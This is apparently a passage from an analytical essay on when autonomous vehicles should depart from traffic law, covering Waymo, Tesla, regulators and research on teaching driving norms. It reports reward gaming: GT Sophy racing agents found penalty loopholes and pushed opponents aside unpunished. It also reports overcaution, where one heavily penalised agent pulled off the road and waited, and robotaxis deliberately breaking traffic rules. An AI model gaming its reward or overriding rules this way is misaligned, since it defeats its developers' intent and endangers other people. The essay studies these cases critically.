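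Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), after a traffic stop the officer leaves the notice of noncompliance in the car with the registration and insurance papers, or gives it to a company representative at the scene. The manufacturer must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer believes the car put someone at risk of injury. A company that fails to do so may lose its permit.

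News reports called these notices tickets, but the DMV's instructions mention no fine. The notices put pressure on a company because the DMV controls its permit. Jacobs reports in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis* that the DMV can limit where a fleet operates and how fast it travels, and can suspend or revoke the permit if the manufacturer cannot fix a problem. Phil Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety researcher cited by Speedway Media, thinks that a fine of a few hundred dollars would mean little to a large company, but that a record of violations lets the DMV act on patterns. This suits a fleet with one shared policy, where if one car makes an illegal U-turn, the others may do the same. But a notice to a company does not meet the tracing condition, because it does not identify anyone there who understood what the car would do.

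On 17 November 2026, the DMV banned Waymo from California's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The company linked the stoppage to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways* (2026). The same day, Waymo paused freeway driving throughout the United States (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It had been offering freeway trips in five areas, including Phoenix and Miami.

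People took an entire fleet off the freeways in a day, but only after the incidents. Whether Waymo had meaningful control beforehand depends on whether someone there knew, when the company first sent the cars onto the freeway, how they would handle a construction zone.

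## When to follow the law and when to follow custom

California can now notify a company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, as the Waymo car in San Bruno did with its U-turn. But human drivers often break minor rules, sometimes for good reasons. A car that will not cross a double yellow line to pass a parked delivery lorry may sit for ten minutes while a queue builds behind it. Developers therefore have to decide what a car should do when the law requires one thing and most drivers do another.

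### Reasons to drive as other people do

People on the road rely on each other to behave as expected. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h brakes hard for a pedestrian who has already decided to wait. A driver 15 metres behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers almost 21 metres before braking, and hits the car even if both vehicles brake equally well. The driver behind would normally be blamed for following too closely. But many people follow that closely, and a car whose designers ignore this will probably have more collisions.

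David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, made a similar argument in June 2025. SFist, a San Francisco news site, quotes him saying that an assertive driver is "more predictable" because the driver does what people expect of other humans.

Too much caution also delays people. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes a passenger whose Waymo waited several minutes behind a double-parked car while someone unloaded furniture. Everyone behind the Waymo, none of whom had chosen a cautious taxi, had to wait too.

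Sometimes the rules themselves conflict. Chris Ludwick, another Waymo product manager, gave Bindley the example of a delivery lorry blocking the lane. Drivers are not supposed to cross a double yellow line, but they are not supposed to obstruct traffic either. A human would go around the lorry, and Waymo's cars now do the same. The car cannot obey both rules, so its designers have to decide which one matters more.

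### Reasons to keep to the rules

Predictability is a reason for a car to drive consistently, including when that differs from how most people drive. A car that always stops fully at a stop sign is predictable even where most people roll through. Until 2025, Waymo's cars were known for waiting at stop signs and letting other drivers in. Drivers in San Francisco could learn to expect this, and a Waymo is easy to recognise. Margines's argument is stronger for visitors who have never seen a robotaxi, and for cars that look like any other.

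Custom can also be dangerous or unfair. In the Wisconsin study by Shaon and colleagues, most drivers did not yield to pedestrians who stopped to watch the traffic. Drivers created that custom and benefit from it. Pedestrians go along with it because stepping out could get them killed, so their compliance doesn't show that they accept it.

A large fleet can also change the custom that it copies. Suppose human drivers on a road average 65 mph, and each automated car drives 1 mph faster than the average of all the traffic. If automated cars make up a share p of the traffic, the overall average settles at

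v = 65 + p / (1 − p)

If automated cars drive slightly faster than the average, they raise the average speed by only 0.1 mph when they make up a tenth of the cars. The increase is 1 mph when they make up half and 9 mph when they make up nine-tenths, because by then they are mostly matching each other's speed. The model is crude, since developers could cap the speed and human drivers might speed up too. By the same arithmetic, a fleet that drove slightly slower than the average would slow the whole road down.

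Finally, companies gain from faster trips. Ludwick told Bindley that assertive driving was "really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco." Saving 30 seconds on each of Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides would free about 4,200 hours of car time a week to sell to other customers. Passengers and the drivers behind them would benefit too, so the company's interest does not make the change wrong, but it is a reason to want independent evidence that the change does not leave pedestrians worse off.

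### Tesla's rolling stops

In 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving Beta, could take them through all-way stops (junctions where every driver has a stop sign) without stopping, at up to 5.6 mph. According to CarExpert, an Australian motoring site, Tesla had promoted this as part of an "Assertive" mode, which also followed other cars more closely and changed lanes more often. The car would roll through only if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction, and if every road into it had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature. After two meetings with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, it agreed to remove it with a software update.

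Tesla could reasonably have argued that a human driver stops partly to get time to look each way, whereas the car's cameras cover several directions at once. A full stop seems to protect no one if the junction has nobody near it.

The weakness is the condition that the car detects nobody. A full stop matters most to someone the cameras miss, such as a child behind a hedge, who can safely step out in front of a stationary car but not a rolling one. If each recalled car made ten rolling stops a day, the fleet would make about 540,000. If the cameras missed someone at one stop in 100,000, that would happen about five times a day. Most of those people would be unharmed at such a low speed, but the risk would bring them very little benefit. A car that brakes and accelerates at a moderate 2 m/s² loses only about 1.25 seconds by stopping fully instead of rolling through at 5.6 mph.

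The recall also matters as a precedent, because NHTSA treated deliberate law-breaking by software as a safety defect without waiting for a crash.

### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

Waymo changed its cars' driving more gradually. In June 2025, SFist reported that the cars had begun to move off at crosswalks when a pedestrian had almost cleared the road. The site said human drivers commonly do this, though it is technically against the rules. William Riggs, the University of San Francisco researcher who had been documenting the changes, said he was seeing much more anticipation and assertiveness.

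By December, Ludwick was saying openly that Waymo wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive", because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. Bindley collected accounts of the results. Two Waymos changed lanes at the same moment in a two-lane tunnel, where the driver behind had never seen anyone change lanes. Another set off from a four-way stop with the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes seconds later without signalling. One resident had heard from a friend about a Waymo that rolled through a stop sign, although the company says its cars are designed to stop fully.

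These are a few anecdotes, some second-hand, so they do not show how often the cars break rules. They also include both conduct that Waymo chose and conduct that may be a fault. Ludwick explained why the cars cross a double line to pass a lorry, but would not comment on particular incidents of rule-breaking. It is hard to think of a reason for not signalling. If the missing signal was a side effect of training the cars to be more assertive, Waymo should say so and fix it.

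Margines said that driving more like humans had made the cars safer, but SFist had not seen the data behind this claim. Waymo also told Bindley that its cars have 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers. That impressive figure compares Waymo's cars with people, but testing the claim about assertiveness requires comparing them with Waymo's own earlier, more cautious software. The company could publish the number of crashes and near misses on the same streets before and after the change, with pedestrians counted separately.

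Marc Schreiber's experience is slight evidence against the claim that assertive cars are more predictable. He was in a crosswalk in front of a Waymo, and it began to accelerate as soon as he had passed the front of the car. This surprised him, and he guessed correctly that the company had made its cars more aggressive. Accelerating this early saves the passenger a second or two, but it puts a moving car close behind pedestrians before they reach the kerb, which leaves them no room to turn back.

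### Speed profiles and "Mad Max"

Tesla lets its customers choose how assertive the car is. In the United States, its driver-assistance software has five speed profiles, called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max, which affect the car's speed and how often it overtakes and changes lanes. According to Shepardson's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode*, Tesla reposted a description of Mad Max as weaving "through traffic at an incredible pace" and as the right mode for someone running late.

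In October 2025, after drivers reported on social media that the Mad Max profile could exceed speed limits, NHTSA asked Tesla for information about it. Earlier that month, the agency had opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with the software, based on 58 reports of traffic violations that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the reports, a car ran a red light at a junction and then crashed. The investigation covers the software as a whole rather than Mad Max in particular.

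Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that complaints had risen to 62 by December and that NHTSA later gave Tesla until 23 February 2026 to answer its questions. The investigation was still active in March, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*. That headline refers to the escalation of a separate investigation, into how the software performs when camera visibility is poor.

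In the latest step, on 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a file on a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis speed through active school zones (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). The evidence so far is thin, with three social media videos, four incidents by NHTSA's count, and no crashes or injuries. The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to open a formal investigation, which could lead to a recall.

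Tesla usually answers complaints about its driver-assistance software by saying that the driver is responsible. NHTSA agrees that the person behind the wheel must obey the law, and so do the police in Parker, Colorado. TechRadar's *'I wasn't driving'* describes a driver they stopped for going 64 mph in a 45 mph zone, who said that Autopilot had been on. A car has twice as much kinetic energy at 64 mph as at 45, and the driver could have slowed down, so it seems right to hold the driver responsible.

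Tesla has made it harder for drivers to control their cars' speed. Owners could once set a maximum speed for its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software, but Tesla removed the setting in 2025. In August 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, confirmed that it would not return, according to *特斯拉确认不会恢复 FSD 用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Some owners complain that the Standard speed profile is too fast, while others find that even the faster Mad Max profile sometimes drives below the limit. The same profile can also behave differently after an update. Drivers can still choose a gentler profile or take over, but they pay the fines for a speed that Tesla selects and can change. A robotaxi has no driver whom Tesla could hold responsible.

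European regulators disagree about whether the driver's responsibility is enough to justify approving Tesla software that can break speed limits. Tesla does not offer Mad Max in Europe, but a "speed offset" lets the driver choose how far the car can exceed the limit. TimesLIVE's *Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns* (2026) reports that Estonia approved the software despite its concerns about speeding, because the driver remains responsible, and that Denmark's road authority takes a similar view of responsibility. The Swedish Transport Administration recommended in April 2026 that the European Union reject the software unless Tesla removed its ability to break speed limits. It argued that letting automated systems "systematically exceed" the limits could undermine the law and the safety benefits of automation.

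The Swedish objection is stronger. A fine gives one driver a reason to slow down, but it does little about a feature that offers every owner the same choice. *Tesla faces Full Self-Driving pushback in EU over ‘speeding’*, an article on the Tesla enthusiast site Teslarati, replies that American drivers mostly treat speed limits as minimums. That may describe some highways fairly well, but people who live beside them may still think drivers should slow down.

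### What 18 experts would allow

*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 experts about breaking rules in routine driving. Twelve came from universities and six from industry, with expertise ranging from motion planning to ethics and law. They first described what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. Suryana and colleagues sorted the answers into 13 kinds of reason, including safety, legal compliance, efficiency, comfort and adaptation to local norms.

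The experts then watched a video of one scenario. A passenger is on the way to an important meeting when the car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid overtaking, and no safe place to pass is in sight, but the opposite lane is empty for now.

Only one expert, who specialises in the law on automated vehicles, said the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several said it should overtake even though this would break the rule. They argued that a car crawling behind a cyclist holds up traffic, frustrates its passengers and may make the cyclist anxious. Others expected a human driver to take control and overtake, which is not possible in a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel.

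One of the experts would let cars depart from the posted speed limit to match traffic when keeping to the limit would increase risk. The same expert wanted cars to obey the law at roundabouts where local drivers routinely ignore it. These views are consistent because the expert put safety ahead of local habit in both cases.

Suryana and colleagues drew three guidelines from the interviews. Safety always comes first. Where strict obedience to the law conflicts with values such as comfort, efficiency or the environment, a car may act pragmatically, as long as safety is fully maintained. Obeying the law remains the default, and any departure needs a justification and careful limits.

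The interviews support overtaking less strongly than they first appear to. The researchers asked what the car would do, so experts who didn't say what it should do may not have objected to its staying put. The paper also counts one expert as favouring overtaking but later describes the same person as someone who advocates following the rules strictly. Most of the experts worked in the Netherlands, Britain or the United States, and the researchers interviewed no one specifically as a cyclist, although several experts made claims about how cyclists feel.

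The guidelines also depend heavily on what "safety is fully maintained" means. A lane that is empty when the car pulls out may not stay empty. Suppose the car is doing 40 km/h and the cyclist 20 km/h, and the car has to gain 25 metres on her to pull out, pass and return to its lane. This takes 4.5 seconds, during which the car travels 50 metres and an oncoming vehicle at 50 km/h travels about 63. The car therefore needs to see about 113 metres of clear road before it pulls out, and more for a safety margin. According to the video's description, no safe passing zone is visible, which suggests that the car cannot see that far. In that case, the lawyer was right about what the car should do, even if obedience to the law is not the main reason.

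### Whose expectations define good driving

Waymo has proposed a broader standard for settling such questions. Waymo's *Introducing Drivership* defines good driving by how well a driver's behaviour matches society's expectations, within the limits of what is physically and technologically possible. The framework covers courtesy and custom as well as safety, and distinguishes between three kinds of expectation:

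- Normative expectations are beliefs about how people ought to drive.
- Empirical expectations are predictions of how people will drive, based on how they have driven before.
- Furtherance expectations concern what drivers could do to make the roads work better for everyone.

Waymo gives the example of drunk driving. People have an empirical expectation that some drivers will be drunk, but a normative expectation that drivers should be sober. Sober driving would also save lives, so it meets a furtherance expectation. Under the framework, good driving is based on normative expectations, so a company cannot defend its cars' conduct merely by pointing out that most people drive that way. The framework also leaves room for asking a machine to do better than current custom.

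Drunk driving is an easy case because hardly anyone defends it. At a crosswalk, the driver behind a robotaxi may think the car ought to go as soon as the pedestrian has passed its front bumper, while the pedestrian thinks it ought to wait until she has reached the kerb. Both expectations are normative and both people belong to society, so the framework needs a way to choose between them. Averaging everyone's opinion would favour drivers wherever they outnumber pedestrians. Survey answers also differ between countries, as the Moral Machine showed for dilemma cases.

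Waymo also hears more from its passengers than from pedestrians, so it could follow its framework sincerely and still adopt its customers' expectations.

Expectations should count for more when they come from people who bear the risk and cannot opt out of it. A passenger's wish to save two seconds is therefore a poor reason to override a pedestrian's expectation that a car will stay still until she is clear of it. Pedestrians should not always get their way, though, since someone might expect every car to stop whenever she is near a kerb, which would block the street for little benefit. A city that wanted to apply the framework fairly could ask pedestrians, cyclists and disabled people separately what they expect, and publish the results alongside drivers' answers.

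### A test for departing from the letter of the law

Neither strict obedience nor custom is good enough as a general policy. A better default is that a car obeys the law, and departs from its letter only if the departure meets four conditions:

1. It serves the purpose of the rule.
2. It puts nobody outside the vehicle at more risk than obeying would.
3. Other people can predict it.
4. The maker would defend it publicly.

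The second condition compares breaking the rule with obeying it, so it includes the danger a stationary car can cause. It leaves out the people inside because they gain from a faster trip and can choose another taxi, though their safety matters too. The fourth condition requires a defence that gives the people at risk a reason they could accept. Tesla advertised its rolling stops, but publicity alone does not meet this condition, and a pedestrian does not have to accept being put at risk because someone in the car is running late.

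| Departure from the rule | Purpose served | No added risk to others | Predictable | Publicly defensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a double line to pass a stopped lorry | yes, with a long clear view | yes, with a long clear view | yes | yes |
| Rolling through a stop sign | doubtful | no | partly | hardly |
| Speeding with traffic on a motorway | disputed | disputed | yes | disputed |
| Speeding near pedestrians | no | no | often | no |

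A double line is there mainly to prevent head-on collisions, so a car that crosses it only when it can see that nobody is coming still serves that purpose. If the car passes the lorry at 15 km/h and spends 30 metres in the opposite lane, it is there for 7.2 seconds, during which an oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 100 metres. It therefore needs at least 130 metres of clear road, and the lorry may block the view. On a bend or just before the top of a hill, the car should wait or find another route.

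Passing the cyclist is harder to justify than passing the lorry, even with the same clear view. She is moving, so the car is delayed but not stuck. Following her at 20 km/h instead of driving at 40 adds 90 seconds to every kilometre. That delay may be worth avoiding on a long road, but it would not justify much risk to her or to anyone coming the other way.

The legal expert raises the most serious objection to allowing either manoeuvre. A legislature can change a bad rule, and a company that decides for itself which laws to follow is making a decision that belongs to the public. Another expert pointed out that British law already allows drivers to overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph. Writing an exception into the law is the better solution, because it applies to everyone and critics can contest it before it takes effect. But legislatures are slow, and a car stuck behind a lorry obstructs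 other people. It seems acceptable for Waymo to cross the line in the meantime, if it tells regulators when its cars do so and ends the practice if they object.

The main problem with a self-driving car making rolling stops is that they don't protect a person its sensors have missed. A San Francisco resident told Bindley that she does rolling stops herself when it is safe, and does not want to be stuck behind a Waymo that stops fully when nobody is around. She also does not entirely trust the cars to judge the risk. Her annoyance is understandable, but it lasts about a second, and a full stop protects people even when the car's judgement is wrong.

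Speeding with traffic is the most disputed case. Suppose the limit on a motorway is 65 mph and everyone else is doing 75. If the next lane has 24 vehicles per mile, about 240 vehicles an hour will overtake a car that keeps to the limit, and each pass is a chance for someone to make a mistake. A car that matches their speed avoids most of this overtaking. But it has a third more energy in a crash, gives its sensors less time to detect hazards, and endangers the people around it to save 74 seconds over ten miles. The car could often keep to the limit in the slow lane instead, where other drivers expect slower vehicles.

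Whether obeying the speed limit is more dangerous than matching traffic is a factual question, and the answer probably differs from road to road. A maker that wants its cars to speed should have to show, for each type of road, that speeding reduces the risk to other people. Matching traffic cannot justify Mad Max mode, because a car that weaves through traffic is going faster than the vehicles around it. On streets with pedestrians, the case for matching traffic mostly disappears, because the extra speed adds to their risk. If the evidence favoured a higher speed on some motorway, the maker could take it to the authority that sets the limit, which could then raise the limit for human drivers as well.

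## How a learned system is taught norms, and what it learns

Suppose a developer wants a car to wait until a pedestrian reaches the kerb. The developer cannot write that norm directly into a learned policy, so they have to train it on something measurable, such as collisions, people's choices between two manoeuvres, or points in a game. The measure is a proxy for the norm. Training improves the policy's score on the proxy whether or not its conduct improves. A proxy error is the gap between conduct that scores well and the conduct people wanted.

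### Sportsmanship in a racing game

GT Sophy is a racing agent for Gran Turismo, a realistic PlayStation driving simulation. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues trained it by trial and error on ten to twenty consoles at once (*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, 2022). Ten times a second, it chose how hard to accelerate or brake and how far to steer, and its main reward was the distance it advanced along the track. Within a day or two, it could lap faster than 95% of the human players in the comparison data.

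Racing also has an etiquette, which human judges called stewards enforce. Stewards accept a little accidental contact, but a driver who causes a more serious collision may have to slow to 100 km/h in set parts of the track. The rules are ambiguous, so stewards consider the context, including how the contact affected each car's race. The game's data showed GT Sophy that two cars had touched but not who was at fault, so contact had to serve as a proxy for fault.

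Sony AI's team first trained its racing agent with a penalty for every contact. According to *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022), this sometimes made the agent brake needlessly around other cars and give way when they approached. To show the effect clearly, the team trained one agent with very large penalties. It avoided collisions by pulling off to the side of the road, waiting for the other cars to pass and then driving round alone.

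The team then tried to penalise only the collisions the agent caused. They had too few labelled collisions to train a classifier to assign blame, so they wrote rules by hand after talking to stewards. Every version had loopholes, and training produced agents that could hit an opponent without triggering a penalty. Just over a week before GT Sophy's first public races in July 2021, the team tested it against skilled drivers at Polyphony Digital, which makes the game. The agents pushed opponents out of the way and blocked them aggressively. The testers warned that stewards would disqualify such agents.

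Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) says that the agent was crashing into opponents "on purpose". The phrase fits because the collisions gained places and did not come from poor car control, but it does not mean that the agent knew it was cheating. Under the team's rules, a shove that triggered no penalty was a good move.

In the week that remained, the team switched to three penalties, which they weighted and added together.

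| Penalty | When it applies | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Any collision | the agent touches another car, whoever is at fault | fixed |
| Rear-end | the agent hits a car in front of it | square of the difference in velocity |
| Unsporting collision (one track only) | the agent rear-ends or sideswipes a car on a straight, or collides in a curve, unless an opponent ran into it from behind there | fixed |

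The rear-end penalty is nine times as large at a closing speed of 30 km/h as at 10 km/h. The any-collision penalty ensures that no contact goes unpenalized. The other two increase the penalty for clear fouls, so the general penalty can stay low enough not to make the agent timid. The penalties are deliberately unfair to GT Sophy, which loses points even when someone else drives into it. When the team removed parts of these penalties as a test, the agents became much more aggressive, and stewards and test drivers judged them far too unsporting.

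How the agent treated other cars also depended on the opponents it trained against. Training only against the game's built-in drivers made it too aggressive, because their behaviour varied too little. Against accident-prone opponents, it learned that being near another car usually led to a collision, so it kept away and stopped being competitive. Training against copies of itself was not enough either. A human may brake for a corner a fraction of a second earlier than GT Sophy would, and an agent that has never encountered this will hit the human from behind and be at fault. The team eventually chose a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved earlier agents.

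The team also saved many versions of GT Sophy during training, compared their speed and collisions, and had a committee choose the most competitive and best behaved. Test drivers then raced against those versions and reported how it felt. So some of GT Sophy's sportsmanship came from human selection rather than the reward function.

The human team won in July 2021 by 86 points to 70, and GT Sophy won the October rematch by 104 to 52. Peter Wurman, who led the project, called it "the first real AI that we could call a good sport," but in July the stewards gave the agents two collision penalties and a warning, and the humans one penalty. In October's longest race, the agents received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. These numbers are too small to rank the two sides, but GT Sophy seems to have been about as sporting as its opponents.

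GT Sophy became a permanent part of Gran Turismo 7 in November 2023, and version 3.0 followed in December 2025. Sony AI also describes newer research that could change how developers teach such agents. In one project, a language model writes the reward function from an instruction such as "drive fast while staying on the track and avoiding collisions", and the resulting agents can compete with GT Sophy. This saves a lot of labour, but "avoiding collisions" was the team's own first attempt, and it does not specify which contact is acceptable. Another method lets people adjust a trained agent, for example to drive more conservatively, with as few as 100 laps of extra data, compared with 80,000 for an earlier method. If something similar worked for cars, a fleet operator could respond much sooner to complaints about how its cars drive.

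### Penalising the risk to other people

A contact penalty teaches nothing about a dangerous moment that happens to end well. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, penalise risk instead. Their method, safe reinforcement learning, keeps risk separate from the ordinary reward for speed, progress and smooth driving. Training looks for the policy with the highest reward whose expected total risk cost, D, stays below a limit, η. It does this by raising

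J − λ(D − η)

where J is the expected total reward and λ is a penalty rate that increases as long as the cost exceeds the limit. In an ordinary reward function, enough progress can make up for any risk, but here it cannot do so once the policy reaches the limit. The limit applies to an average over many drives, though, so a policy could still take a large risk occasionally if it was cautious the rest of the time.

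The risk cost at each moment is a weighted sum of the average-risk, equality and worst-off terms from Geisslinger's planner, without its responsibility term. Geisslinger's planner calculates these terms on the road for each candidate trajectory, whereas Li and Okhrin use them only to train the policy. The trained policy uses information about its surroundings to choose a target speed and a position across the road. This information includes the eight nearest vehicles and the four nearest pedestrians or cyclists, so a fifth person at a busy crosswalk would not appear in its input.

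Danger is rare even in training. The cost was close to zero most of the time, with occasional spikes, so a policy that learned equally from every moment would learn little about risk. Li and Okhrin therefore store past moments and replay the most informative ones more often. A moment is informative if its outcome differed greatly from what the system had predicted. They measure this error separately for reward (δ_r) and for risk cost (δ_c), and give each moment the priority

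p = w_r |δ_r| + w_c |δ_c|

with more weight on whichever error is larger. Suppose an ordinary moment has a reward error of 1 and a cost error of 0.2, and a near miss has a reward error of 1 and a cost error of 5. The weights are then 5/6 and 1/6 for the ordinary moment, and 1/6 and 5/6 for the near miss. Their priorities are about 0.87 and 4.33, so if replay is proportional to priority, the policy learns from the near miss five times as often.

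Li and Okhrin trained their policies on 1,300 scenes rebuilt in a simulator from Waymo's recordings of real traffic, and tested them on 75 others. The table gives the average risks under the strictest of three cost limits, except for the second policy, which has no limit because its risk cost is another penalty in the reward.

| Policy | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.082 | 0.398 |
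| Everyone's risk, as a penalty in the reward | 0.045 | 0.158 |
| Everyone's risk, with a limit but no priority replay | 0.049 | 0.165 |
| Car's own risk only, with a limit and priority replay | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Everyone's risk, with a limit and priority replay | 0.029 | 0.071 |

Priority replay more than halved the risk to others when the policy counted everyone's risk. As in Geisslinger's simulations, most of the benefit came from considering risk at all. The selfish policy reduced the risk to others by 75% and the ethical one by 82%, but the gap between them is uncertain because the results varied so much between scenes. Li and Okhrin conclude that protecting other people also protects the car. This held under the two stricter limits, but under the loosest one the car's own risk was lower with the selfish policy (0.025) than with the ethical one (0.031).

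The test measured the same estimated risk that training had lowered, and that estimate has a serious gap. It sets the probability of a collision to zero whenever the car and the other road user, treated as rectangles on their expected paths, would not overlap. An expected gap of 10 centimetres between the car and a cyclist therefore gives the same collision probability as a gap of 2 metres, although the closer pass would frighten her and the car could hit her if she wobbled. The simulation also assumes that the car detects everyone perfectly. For pedestrians and cyclists, the risk calculation starts with the path they actually took, which no car on a street could know in advance, and adds some random error.

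In one test scene, the car follows a cyclist on a two-lane road with dense oncoming traffic. The policy without a risk cost tries to overtake and leaves her very little room, while the full ethical policy stays behind her. Li and Okhrin describe this as socially acceptable and ethically aligned. It is certainly better driving, but a policy that had learned only to avoid oncoming cars would also stay behind. Running the scene again with an empty oncoming lane would help show whether the policy leaves room because of the risk to the cyclist.

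### Learning from two people's choices

Developers can ask people which of two actions is better instead of writing a formula for good conduct. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to dilemmas in which braking cannot prevent a collision. The "head" is a component that takes over in these cases and chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right.

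The researchers wrote 200 scenarios, using 160 for training and 40 for testing. A written codebook gave each scenario two correct answers, one utilitarian and one Kantian. The utilitarian answer was whichever action injured the fewest pedestrians. This was to stay on course in 60 scenarios, swerve left in 100 and swerve right in 40. The Kantian answer was always to stay on course. Separately, human raters saw pairs of trajectories and chose the more ethically appropriate one in each.

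A reward model then learned to score actions so that the scores predicted these choices. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, under which the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

where R is the total score of each trajectory. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 point raises it to 73%, and a lead of 2 points to 88%. The driving policy then trained on a mixture of 70% learned score and 30% fixed safety rules.

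The policy trained on human feedback gave the utilitarian answer in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). When the researchers instead trained directly on a reward they had designed, agreement with the utilitarian answer peaked at 90.3%. (No whole number out of 40 gives 90.3%, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.) Mbrice and colleagues report that the policy trained on human feedback departed from minimising casualties in about half of the scenarios "in favor of self-sacrifice", which the raters had rewarded. They conclude that it learned ethics as people practise it rather than as philosophers define it.

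Two people supplied all of these preferences. Both came from a college population and had never formally studied Kantian or utilitarian ethics. If the public were evenly split on whether a car should sacrifice its passengers, two people chosen at random would both favour sacrifice a quarter of the time. A reward model trained on their preferences could then be mistaken for a model of everyone's. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate these raters' quirks from what people in general prefer, and this limitation undermines their broad conclusion about human ethics.

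A simpler explanation for the low score is that the policy never swerved left, which was the correct answer in half the scenarios. It therefore could not have scored above 50% overall, and a policy that always swerved left would have reached that without looking at the scenario. It's hard to see why raters who admired sacrifice would object to swerving in one particular direction. The researchers' utilitarian answer also counts only pedestrians, so a swerve that endangers the passengers to spare everyone outside should usually match it.

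The researchers can fairly reply that their system learned to swerve left once they removed the human feedback, so the problem must have arisen when they introduced it. But the fault could lie in the reward model as well as in the raters. During training, the learned score levelled off while the true casualty results kept getting worse, which the researchers attribute to "overfitting to human preference noise". They also say that the self-sacrifice was not an artifact of model failure. These explanations are hard to reconcile, and a larger group of raters would help to decide between them.

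The Kantian policy learned its answer reliably, but it could have done so while ignoring every pedestrian. Mbrice and colleagues rightly treat this result as a check that their software works, not as evidence of Kantian reasoning. The label "Kantian" is also doubtful, since a car that swerves towards one person to avoid five does not use that person as a means. Like Foot's trolley driver, the car would avoid the five just as well if the one person were not there.

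### Learning from games that go well

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, looked for norms in how people deal with each other from moment to moment. At Tsinghua University in Beijing, 96 adults played a keyboard game in which one player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, on straight paths that crossed. Players could only speed up or slow down, and each game lasted about six seconds. The experiment produced 3,456 games in which both players were human.

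Each player started with 50 points and lost some for every change of speed. The first to cross gained 50. In a collision, both players lost all their points, and then the vehicle lost a further 100 and the pedestrian 150. Ignoring the points lost for changing speed, a player who gives way keeps 50 points and one who gets across first has 100. On average, the pedestrian therefore does better by pressing on unless the chance of a collision exceeds 20%, and the vehicle unless it exceeds 25%, which are risks people would not accept on a street.

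Yang and colleagues sorted the games by the players' combined score and compared the best with the worst. In the best games, one player typically held a steady speed and yielded while the other accelerated through. The researchers identified three principles behind this success and defined a measure for each.

**Outcome predictability** means that both players can tell early on who will go first. A neural network watched the last second of play and estimated the probabilities of three outcomes: pedestrian first, vehicle first or collision. The researchers measured uncertainty as entropy:

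h = −Σ p log₂ p

If one outcome is certain, h is 0. If the probabilities are 90%, 5% and 5%, h is about 0.57, and if all three are equally likely, it reaches its maximum of about 1.58. In good games h fell quickly, while in games that ended in a collision it stayed high until late.

**Value alignment** means that one player claims priority and the other gives way. Each player gets an angle

θ = arctan(r_o / r_s)

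where r_s and r_o stand for the player's own reward and the other player's. An angle of 0° represents complete selfishness and 90° complete altruism, so the two angles should add up to about 90°. But the researchers calculate both rewards from the players' speeds. When the angles are added, most of the terms seem to cancel, and the total is 90° whenever the two current speeds, adjusted for role, average out to the mean speed in the data. Two players who both held the mean speed until they collided would count as perfectly aligned. Similarly, a pedestrian who slowed down because she was confused would count as generous.

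**Advantage awareness** means that players take account of who is better placed. Someone who starts closer or faster should usually go first. The researchers also count the vehicle's smaller collision penalty as an advantage, so they tell the vehicle to be somewhat more assertive and the pedestrian to be more cautious. This fits the human games, in which the vehicle went first more often even when the starting conditions were balanced.

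The third principle describes the players' behaviour well but would be a bad rule for a street. It gives priority to the party who can do more damage, because the other has more to lose. The law of due care requires nearly the opposite. A system should not be taught such a custom just because people follow it.

### Turning slow decisions into a fast policy

Yang and colleagues tested whether five lightweight language models, one each from the GPT, Llama, Gemini, DeepSeek and Doubao families, could use these principles. Even these models were too slow to play live, so the researchers took 6,924 moments from the human games and had each model control one player for two seconds while the other repeated its recorded actions. The network that estimated outcomes then scored the results.

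When given only a description of the game, four of the models had a higher estimated risk of collision than the human players. GPT-5.4-Mini had a lower risk, but it went first less often. Asking the models to work out the other player's intentions did not significantly help, and telling them to put safety first made them too cautious. With the three principles in their instructions, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama had fewer expected collisions than the human players and went first about as often.

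The researchers used distillation, in which a small, fast network learns to copy the decisions of a large, slow model, so that the system could play against people in real time. They recorded DeepSeek's decisions under each set of instructions and trained a separate small network on each set of records. Each network takes in the last second of play and chooses a target speed and whether to accelerate, brake or hold speed.

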